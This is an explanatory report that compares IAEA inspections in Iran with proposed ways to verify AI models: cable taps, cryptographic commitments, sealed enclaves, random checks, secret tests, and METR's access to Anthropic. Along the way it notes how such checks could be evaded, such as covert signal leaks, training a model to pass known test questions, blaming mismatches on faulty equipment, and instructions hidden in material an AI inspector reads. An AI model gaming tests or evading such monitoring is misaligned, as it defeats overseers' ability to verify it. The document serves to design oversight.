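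On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement, but he started talks on how to apply it after the attacks. On 9 September, in Cairo, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an arrangement for resuming inspections.

The text is confidential, but according to the IAEA (2025), it covered every nuclear facility in Iran and required Iran to report on the bombed sites and the material in them. Iran would follow its new internal procedures before granting access, and the two sides would review how to inspect each site. The text did not change either side's legal rights.

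The Cairo arrangement partly worked at sites the bombs had missed. Najafi (2025), in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, said Iran had approved every request to visit them. Iran did not report on the bombed sites or let inspectors into them. At the end of September, the Security Council's earlier sanctions resolutions came back into effect at the request of Britain, France and Germany. Iran disputed their legality and declared the arrangement void. After the Board adopted a critical resolution on 20 November, Iran formally ended the arrangement. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* cites an agency finding that Iran had taken no steps to implement it.

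### The 2026 war and the November Board meeting

The agency kept asking for access. On 6 February 2026 it told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20% and 60%, and it asked to check the stock. It also wanted to examine a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared the plant in June 2025, and inspectors had been due to visit on the day the bombing began. The agency offered to start by reviewing the plant's design documents at an office in Tehran.

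Grossi attended American-Iranian talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped.

Since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power station, in June and September. In September the Board reported Iran's breach to the Security Council, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) records. The Council met in October, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic because China and Russia can veto sanctions.

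Before the Board met again in November, the agency reported that it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use. It did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether the plant held any uranium. Grossi suggested "incremental steps" towards normal inspections (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). At the meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). By then inspectors had gone 17 months without checking material they should verify every month.

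Even full access might not settle what happened to the uranium. If inspectors entered the tunnels and found 400 kg of the 60% material, the missing 40.9 kg would contain about 24.5 kg of uranium-235, close to the 25 kg benchmark. It might be under rubble at another site or in a secret store, or it might have escaped as gas when a bomb hit a cylinder. Records from seals and cameras might have shown which had happened, but those records ended when the bombing began.

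### Does being attacked excuse a refusal?

Iran argues that safeguards depend on a minimum of security, which the attacks destroyed. Najafi told the Board in November 2025 that nobody had attacked safeguarded facilities containing nuclear material in this way before. The bombed sites were probably contaminated inside, and the threat of further strikes made it unsafe to send even Iranian staff. Najafi also complained that governments that had attacked Iran or refused to condemn the attacks were now demanding cooperation. In November 2026 he said that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

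Iran also fears that information from inspections will leak. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports that Iran raised this concern after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Iran says it will resume full safeguards when conditions permit.

The four Western governments reply that safeguards obligations are not negotiable. Speaking for all four, Farrey (2026) acknowledged in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* that safety concerns had affected inspections, but cited the IAEA's view that no technical or safety reason now prevented access. The four also point out that Iran's failure to cooperate began long before the bombing. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and UNSC resolutions in Iran* (2026), Britain, France and Germany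 add that they took no part in the strikes.

The Western case seems legally stronger, because the safeguards agreement remains in force and the IAEA says a state cannot suspend it under any circumstances. But Iran's fear of revealing targets is reasonable. The Board has asked Grossi to report the amount and location of Iran's uranium, and the United States sits on the Board. The agency's June 2026 report became public within a week.

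Iran's argument is much weaker for undamaged sites such as the Tehran research reactor. The reactor's location is well known, and Iran let inspectors into the undamaged sites in late 2025. The argument does not explain why inspectors have since seen only Bushehr.

Managed access might let inspectors verify Iran's uranium stock and tell the Board how much they had found without saying where. The Board would have to drop its request for locations, and Iran would have to trust a small team of inspectors not to reveal them. Satellite tracking of the team might also reveal the locations. Iran may still be unwilling, since uncertainty about the stock could help it in negotiations.

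### Faulty restrictions or withdrawn consent?

Managed access fails when inspectors enter under agreed restrictions but still cannot answer their question. This has seldom been the main problem in Iran.

In 2014 Iran gave inspectors managed access to the Gchine uranium mine, which the agency suspected had supplied a secret weapons programme. The agency found that activities there matched Iran's declarations and that the mine could not have produced a substantial amount of nuclear material before 2006. In 2015 the agency wanted to see workshops that had allegedly made parts for a nuclear missile warhead. Iran first showed videos of three workshops, then let inspectors visit the two that were still operating. The inspectors confirmed that these were the workshops described in the intelligence, but this did not prove what had been made there.

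Managed access partly failed during the sampling at Parchin, because inspectors could not choose samples on the spot. Iran's earlier refusal to allow access did more damage, since it gave Iran three and a half years to renovate the site. The clearest design failure was the 2021 understanding on cameras, which left Iran in sole control of the recordings. They would have been better protected if a neutral country had held them until an agreed release date.

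Iran caused most of the other losses by withdrawing its consent. It could do some of this lawfully, since it had never ratified the Additional Protocol, the extra cameras were part of a deal the United States had already left, and any state may reject an inspector. The IAEA therefore lost much of its best access without Iran having to break its safeguards agreement.

Goldschmidt, who was the IAEA's head of safeguards before Heinonen, proposed a remedy in 2008. The Security Council would agree in advance that any state found in breach must temporarily give inspectors wider access to places, people and documents. This would include military sites, with managed access to protect unrelated secrets. Because the rule would not name a country, Goldschmidt hoped Council members would accept it before they had an ally to shield from it. The Council has never adopted the rule, and China and Russia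 would now have reason to oppose it because Iran is their ally.

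## Which of these techniques could be used to inspect model weights?

An AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights, which a program adjusts during training to improve the model's answers. The finished weights determine how the model behaves, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computer chips can run the model. Researchers have proposed several ways for inspectors to check a model without taking a copy, many borrowed from arms control. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through the IAEA's tools one by one. Some of the necessary equipment exists, but nobody has built a complete system.

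### What would inspectors need to confirm?

Suppose a treaty lets a company release a powerful model only after the model passes agreed safety tests. Inspectors would want to know which model the company is running, whether it is the one that passed, how the company trained it, and what it can do.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from a framework that the IAEA uses. Inspectors would check that the host did the computing it declared and that this computing followed the rules. They would also check that the host has no other large computing projects, in known or hidden data centres. They could not learn from a company's public chatbot which models the company uses privately or how it trained them.

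Hosts are unlikely to agree to the simplest solution, which is to give inspectors the weights. A nuclear inspector can weigh a can of plutonium and leave it where it was, but an inspector with a copy of the weights has the product itself. A leak could also harm other countries, and the host cannot consent to that risk on everyone else's behalf, just as it cannot with a centrifuge design. *Summary*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, says that no defence yet stops a determined attacker with the weights from overriding the behaviour the developer trained in.

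### Measuring at the cables

At a fuel factory with a secret room, inspectors measure the plutonium at the room's doors. In a data centre, they could monitor the cables with network taps, which copy the data passing through. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping every cable that carries information between the AI chips and the outside world. The taps would send inspectors only short digital fingerprints of the data, and the host would keep the data itself.

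Taps closer to the chips would show more but are harder to install. According to Baker and colleagues, the links between individual chips carry about a terabyte a second, and tapping them would mean redesigning some of the industry's most advanced hardware. Links between servers carry about a tenth as much, which would still fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. The data centre's outer cables carry far less. Cankaya (2026) estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that tapping them would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, so starting there seems sensible.

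As at the fuel factory, the measurements are of little use if there is another way out. The two sides would have to guard the building and suppress stray signals, such as radio waves or fluctuations on the power lines. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya thinks that keeping hidden signals below kilobits a second is much more achievable than eliminating them. At one kilobit a second, a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years to leak out. A short text would take only seconds, so these measures guard better against the theft of a model than against its secret use.

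Inspectors could also draw up a balance of computing work, using power sensors to estimate roughly how much the chips had done and subtracting what the host had declared. As in a plutonium plant, the margin of error grows with the size of the site. If the estimate for 100,000 chips is off by 5%, the balance could miss the work of 5,000 chips. Baker and colleagues define a large project as one that uses thousands of chips for several months, so an error of that size could hide one.

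As a possible counterpart to the annual stocktaking, inspectors could fill all the memory in a group of machines with random data, then ask for randomly chosen pieces of it back. Machines that return every piece promptly have no room left for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory and hours for the drives, and the host could not use the machines normally during that time.

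### Declarations the host cannot change

The operator of an enrichment plant files mailbox declarations before knowing whether anyone will check them. Cryptographic commitments, like the fingerprints of the punched-card warhead templates, could serve the same purpose in computing. The host could commit to the model's weights, its training data and every answer it gives.

A commitment shows that the host has not altered a record, but the record could have been false from the start. To check, inspectors could choose records at random, much as they choose days to visit enrichment plants, and rerun the computations. For a model in use, they would regenerate one of its answers. For training, they would start from one saved version of the model and repeat the steps that led to the next.

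Two computers can give slightly different results for the same calculation even if nobody cheats, because computers round numbers off and the order of the additions affects the rounding. Cankaya argues that the host can solve this by recording a few details, including the type of chip, the software versions and how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya has used this approach to reproduce the original arithmetic exactly for a small model.

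A model's training is harder to check than its answers, because a training record can contain many reproducible steps and still misstate how the model was trained. Baker and colleagues suggest safeguards such as putting the training data in a verifiably random order and checking that each saved version of the model has memorized its most recent training data. But a random order is impossible when the model generates its own data during training, and researchers have run only a few experiments on these safeguards.

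### Running the weights behind a barrier

Repeating a computation requires loading the real weights, and often a customer's data too, so it has to be done behind an information barrier that releases only the agreed result.

Chip designers such as NVIDIA already sell a version of this, called confidential computing. The host supplies encrypted weights and the inspectors supply encrypted tests, and neither sees the other's data. The chip runs only a program that both have approved, and signs the result so that both sides know which program produced it.

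This may be good enough for two companies, but it is much less reassuring between rival states. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of this and related technology in 2024. Manufacturers often cannot repair a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A state may also suspect that its rival's chipmakers have built in a secret weakness.

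*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a neutral data centre that both sides build, guard and monitor. The host's own data centres would produce the commitments, and the host would later bring the matching data to the neutral site for checking. Harack and colleagues say it is not yet clear that anyone can build a secure enough site.

Cankaya would instead put a sealed computer room inside each of the host's data centres, so that secrets never leave the premises, even in encrypted form. But each additional room is another place that could leak.

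A mathematical technique called a zero-knowledge proof might eventually make the sealed room unnecessary, because the host could use it to show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the weights. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass of a fairly small model through about 2,000 words and word fragments. At that speed, 300 proofs would take 67 hours. The leading models are much larger, and these proofs do not yet reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips.

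### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

Inspectors could use fingerprints to check that the company deployed the model it tested, much as they would compare a warhead with a template. Weights are easier to compare than warheads, because identical files always have the same fingerprint and there is no measurement error. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes checking inside a protected processor that the weights used in testing match those used in training or deployment. MIRI says this could catch a company submitting a weaker model for testing.

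Even a tiny update to the weights changes the fingerprint, so the treaty would have to specify which updates require new tests. Better tools can make a model more capable without changing its weights, so inspectors would also need commitments to the surrounding software.

Inspectors would also need to know that the model with the right fingerprint is the one answering customers. They could pick real answers at random and check that the tested weights reproduce them, just as they could take a reference warhead from a missile on active duty. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that Anthropic has promised a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign each answer to tie it to particular weights.

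### One answer, from commitment to verdict

Suppose the treaty allows a company to use only an approved model, and the company gives 10 million answers a month. Under Cankaya's design, a check could work like this:

1. When the model passes its tests, the host commits to its weights.
2. A customer asks a question, and the answer leaves through a tapped cable. The tap sends a fingerprint of the traffic to both sides. The host calculates the same fingerprint from its own copy, to make sure the tap is not sending anything else.
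3. The host stores the question, the answer and the details needed to repeat the computation.
4. At the end of the month, the inspectors choose 300 answers at random.
5. The host sends the stored records and the weights into the sealed room. The room contains three sets of computers, supplied by the host, the inspectors and a third party.
6. Each set checks the fingerprints, puts the questions to the approved model again, compares the answers and looks for forbidden uses.
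7. The three sets compare their verdicts. If they agree, the verdict leaves the room over a cable that both sides can watch.

If the host cannot produce a record that matches its fingerprint, the host fails the check. If the model gives a different answer the second time, the declaration may be false or a machine may have malfunctioned, so the two sides investigate. They also investigate if the three sets of computers disagree, and in that case no verdict leaves the room.

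The formula for random visits to an enrichment plant also applies here. If 1% of the records are false, each random check has a 99% chance of missing them, so the probability of finding at least one in 300 checks is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |
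| 3,000 | More than 99.9% | 95% |

The total number of records hardly matters, and computers can repeat an answer much faster than inspectors can measure a container of plutonium.

Random checks are unlikely to find rare violations. If only 10 of the 10 million answers came from a forbidden model, 300 checks would have about a 0.03% chance of finding one. Random checks therefore suit a treaty meant to prevent large projects, but not one that requires inspectors to catch even a single dangerous answer.

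If technical faults spoil one honest record in 1,000, each monthly check has a 26% chance of finding at least one mismatch at an innocent company. Cankaya wants the two sides to measure typical error rates beforehand and agree on how to investigate a mismatch. Otherwise a guilty host could blame every mismatch on faulty equipment.

### How do the proposed designs compare?

The main proposals use many of the same parts but rely on different things to make them trustworthy.

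| Design | What it must trust | What exists today | What needs research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Depends on the layer: the host's chips, outside devices or people | Basic chip security; whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work | Secure chips; ways to analyse data from taps and sensors |
| Harack and colleagues | Protected chips or new network hardware, plus a neutral data centre | Confidential computing on some leading chips | Resistance to state hackers; whether the neutral site is possible |
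| Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors with physical access, or secure chips | Visits, chip counts and cameras | Tamper-resistant chips; jointly trusted data centres; better model tests |
| Cankaya | Each side's own computers, physical guards and simple optical parts | Commercial taps and fibre splitters | The complete system, and attempts by experts to defeat it |

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each meant to work without the others. One uses security features in the AI chips, and two use outside devices, one with network taps and the other with sensors that measure things like power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. If three layers each had a 60% chance of catching a violation and were independent, together they would have a 94% chance. In practice they would not be fully independent, because the taps and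 the power sensors, for instance, might both send their data to the same trusted computers.

The layers that rely on people are the easiest to start with. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, any of whom might have noticed a serious violation. But a state could give a secret project to a small, loyal team, and AI is reducing the number of people a project needs.

Harack and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an emergency programme could cover a few important data centres in about a year, and that broader coverage would take one to three years of intense effort. This seems optimistic, given how long the plutonium instrument at Sarov took. Scher and Thiergart think that most of their mechanisms need years of research, but that governments could often make up for missing technology by letting inspectors into data centres.

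Cankaya's design seems the best match for the experience with warheads, where the two sides have never managed to build a complicated machine that both trust. In this design, each side relies on its own computers, so they need to jointly inspect only simple parts, such as glass fibres that split a beam of light. But the design is still a working draft with basic questions open, including how to supply electricity securely to the sealed room. Other researchers seem to be moving in a similar direction. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers have mostly agreed on a minimum design in which the host declares its work and inspectors check it with added devices and a computer cluster whose output is limited.

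Taps cannot reveal a secret data centre, just as surprise visits to a centrifuge hall cannot reveal a secret enrichment plant elsewhere. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), an earlier version of the paper by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, excludes undeclared computers from its scope. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because few companies can make them.

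### Why would inspectors keep their tests secret?

If a company knew the exact questions in a safety test, it could train its model to pass them without making the model safer. Harack and colleagues therefore recommend that states keep at least part of their tests secret.

The host then has reason to worry that a secret test is meant to extract information. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the output to pass or fail, and running the tests through an approved program that does not let them read individual weights. A thousand such results contain at most 1,000 bits, while a terabyte of weights contains 8 trillion. Inspectors could not steal a model this way, but they might still learn something valuable, such as whether it can do a particular military task.

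Harack and colleagues suggest using public tests to check the secret ones. For example, both sides could run a public and a secret test of biological knowledge on the same set of models. If the two tests ranked the models very differently, the host could reasonably ask what the secret one was measuring.

The inspector could also be an AI program that follows up on what it finds, as a human would. The two sides could erase its memory afterwards, which would protect the host better than a human inspector's promise of confidentiality. But the program would have to ignore any instructions hidden in the material it reads, which Cankaya lists as an open problem.

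### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

Inspectors can seal a uranium cylinder to check that the uranium stays inside, but a seal on a computer cannot show that nobody has copied the weights, because copying leaves the original unchanged. The best alternative is to control the chips, since a company needs thousands of them to train a leading model or offer it to millions of people. Scher and Thiergart also suggest keeping the weights in secure, closely monitored data centres. These measures protect less well against a stolen copy that someone runs on a few machines, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even small-scale use of a leading model might be dangerous.

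Dangerous capabilities are also harder to measure than nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and compare it with the 8 kg benchmark, but a test may miss a dangerous ability because it used the wrong questions. MIRI says that in 2026 models are still improving faster than evaluators' ability to test them. A treaty could still require companies to run agreed tests on the right model and act on the results. Inspectors could verify that companies had done so, but not whether the tests were any good.

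Rules for AI also go out of date much faster than rules for nuclear weapons, because the computing needed to reach a given AI capability shrinks every year, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb does not. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit could hold indefinitely, and see verification mainly as a way to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Governments could put the limits in a technical annex, like the IAEA's Subsidiary Arrangements, and update them without renegotiating the treaty. If the host keeps its committed records, inspectors can also later check old computations with better tests.

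## What has been tried with outside evaluators of AI models?

In 2024 Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tried out confidential computing in a small sealed test, with the company supplying the model and the institute the questions. OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, organised the trial. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe how it worked:

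1. Each organisation put its secret on its own server, next to a made-up version in the same format.
2. A researcher wrote the test program using only the made-up versions.
3. Both organisations read the program and the rules on what it could take in and release, then signed their approval.
4. NVIDIA's and Microsoft's checking services confirmed that the enclave, a protected computer in Microsoft's cloud, was running the approved software.
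5. The servers sent the model and the questions to the enclave in encrypted form, and the program ran.
6. The results went to the researcher alone, and the enclave shut down and erased everything else.

Both organisations could see the program and a shared log of every action. The researcher could also see the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), which a company might well want to hide.

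The trial put no real secrets at risk. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a public model from 2019, and the institute supplied five rows from a public set of biology questions, much as Britain and Norway had used cobalt in place of plutonium. Nobody had a reason to attack the enclave, so its success is weak evidence that it would keep out a determined attacker. Trask and colleagues warn that in a larger system, the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model.

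The whole process took 28 minutes, with everyone on one call. The computation took 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. Agreeing would probably take much longer with a valuable model, because the company would have to read every line of the program to rule out a hidden instruction that could copy part of the weights into the results. Participants found the technical detail heavy and suggested something simpler, like the padlock in a web browser.

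### The first test with real secrets

In August 2026 Google went further and used one of its own private models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that secret questions also benefit Google, because they make a good score more credible.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions or the model's answers. The evaluation group AVERI tested the model first, with unreleased questions from MLCommons, a consortium that writes AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with unreleased questions of its own.

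This is much better evidence that companies will accept such a test than the 2024 trial was. But it ran in Google's own cloud, so the evaluators relied on the enclave to keep Google out. Google would also have trouble disputing a bad score without seeing any of the answers. A chemical plant keeps part of each sample so that it can dispute a result, and AI companies may want something similar, such as a third party that can rerun the test.

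### What METR saw at Anthropic

Some compliance questions are about the company, such as how much its AI is speeding up the development of its next models, and no set of test questions can answer them. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, investigated this speedup at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026.

The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its AI models free of charge. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic offered, which includes figures on the stages of training, the computing power used in each area, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. METR also interviewed about 15 employees,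 but it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate depends a good deal on the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
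|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

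METR also guesses that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace doubled, then without AI Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Access to private documents affected what the evaluators found. In August Anthropic had published a report on the risks of its models, which put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2 but added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought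 Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold, which readers of the public version would have had little reason to suspect.

### Redaction compared with managed access

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the company's reason as removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because if faster AI development is dangerous, publishing how to achieve it would make the danger worse. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and a reader cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

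In managed access, the host hides things from the inspectors. Anthropic instead showed METR the evidence and hid it from METR's readers, so the redactions made METR's conclusions much harder for anyone else to check but did not weaken METR's own grounds for them. The OPCW also keeps its inspection reports confidential, but its member states appoint its leadership and can question it, whereas METR answers to no government.

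Anthropic decided what to remove and could remove any non-public information. Under the Additional Protocol, a state also decides what is sensitive, but Article 7 requires it to let inspectors give credible assurance. Anthropic had let METR in voluntarily, so no treaty required it to give outsiders another way to check the findings.

METR did keep the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Chemical inspectors do something similar when they record a host's refusal of a sample in their findings. Disclosing redactions has limits, though, because METR found some hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

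Readers of the public report can still check some of the argument by testing Anthropic's released models and seeing how the estimate changes with different methods. Mowshowitz argues that the released models alone would fit a single jump followed by progress at the old pace, and that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders cannot reproduce those scores. They also cannot check the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted, so they have to rely on METR's judgment about whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

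### Parliament asks for the full report

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused the request on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

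Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne's argument seems strong, because Anthropic's reason for the redactions justifies not publishing the evidence, but a few members of Parliament reading it in private would not help a competitor unless somebody leaked it. The company could reduce that risk by letting them read the report in its offices, just as a state can ask nuclear inspectors to read sensitive design documents on its premises.

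National law may be more reliable than a request. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would compel Anthropic to provide the report, roughly as a warrant compels an unwilling American company to admit OPCW inspectors.

### Other terms of access

METR had reviewed Anthropic's safety claims before, with less access. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts of the report. It did much the same in early 2026 for a report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) published a summary of what the public version left out. An evaluator with both versions can judge whether the redactions mislead the public, but it is still reviewing a case that the company wrote, like a nuclear inspector who can read a plant's accounts but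 can't weigh the plutonium.

Anthropic had more control over another METR review, published on 20 October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could redact or veto the review. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, a veto is worse for the public than redaction. If a company commissioned ten reviews and blocked the three most critical, readers would see seven favourable ones and might never learn that the others existed.

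Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to those terms before Anthropic announced a new policy on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access", that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments, and that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now have desks and company equipment in Anthropic's offices and can use its internal tools. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

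This resembles Votkinsk, where American inspectors lived beside the missile factory, except that METR's staff work inside. People who stay for months can notice things they did not know to ask about, which a sealed test does not allow. They also depend on the host for desks and passwords. Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement at any time, and evaluators who wanted to stay might soften their criticism.

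Britain's experience shows how easily a company can withdraw voluntary access. The government's testing body, now called the AI Security Institute, works with Anthropic and OpenAI to find weaknesses in their models' safeguards. The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes these collaborations as voluntary. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to the institute for testing. Later that month, Kelly (2026) cited reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get access to new models from either company.

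The relationship has apparently survived. Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said on 3 December that the institute continues to test the world's most capable models before release, according to UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). But when Anthropic declined, the institute had no safeguards agreement to invoke and no governing body like the IAEA's Board to report the refusal to.

### What have governments agreed?

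The US government has so far relied on the companies' promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord that includes independent audits. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the message to companies as "police yourselves". Because the accord is voluntary, it gives auditors no right of entry if a company later refuses them access.

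On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek an international agreement on AI called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The independent checks could eventually include inspections, but the compact is still a proposal and gives inspectors no access. Elmore said the AI Security Institute would also publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. If those standards cover how to test a model or record its use, future inspectors could build on them.

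The United States and China have not agreed to inspections either. After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the two countries needed "joint guardrails" but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America, but no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. In September the two governments had set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which would let one side ask the other for an explanation but not check the answer.

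An inspection between the United States and China would be much harder than anything evaluators have tried so far. Google and Anthropic chose to work with evaluators they had little reason to fear, while an American company would have far more reason to worry about a Chinese inspector.
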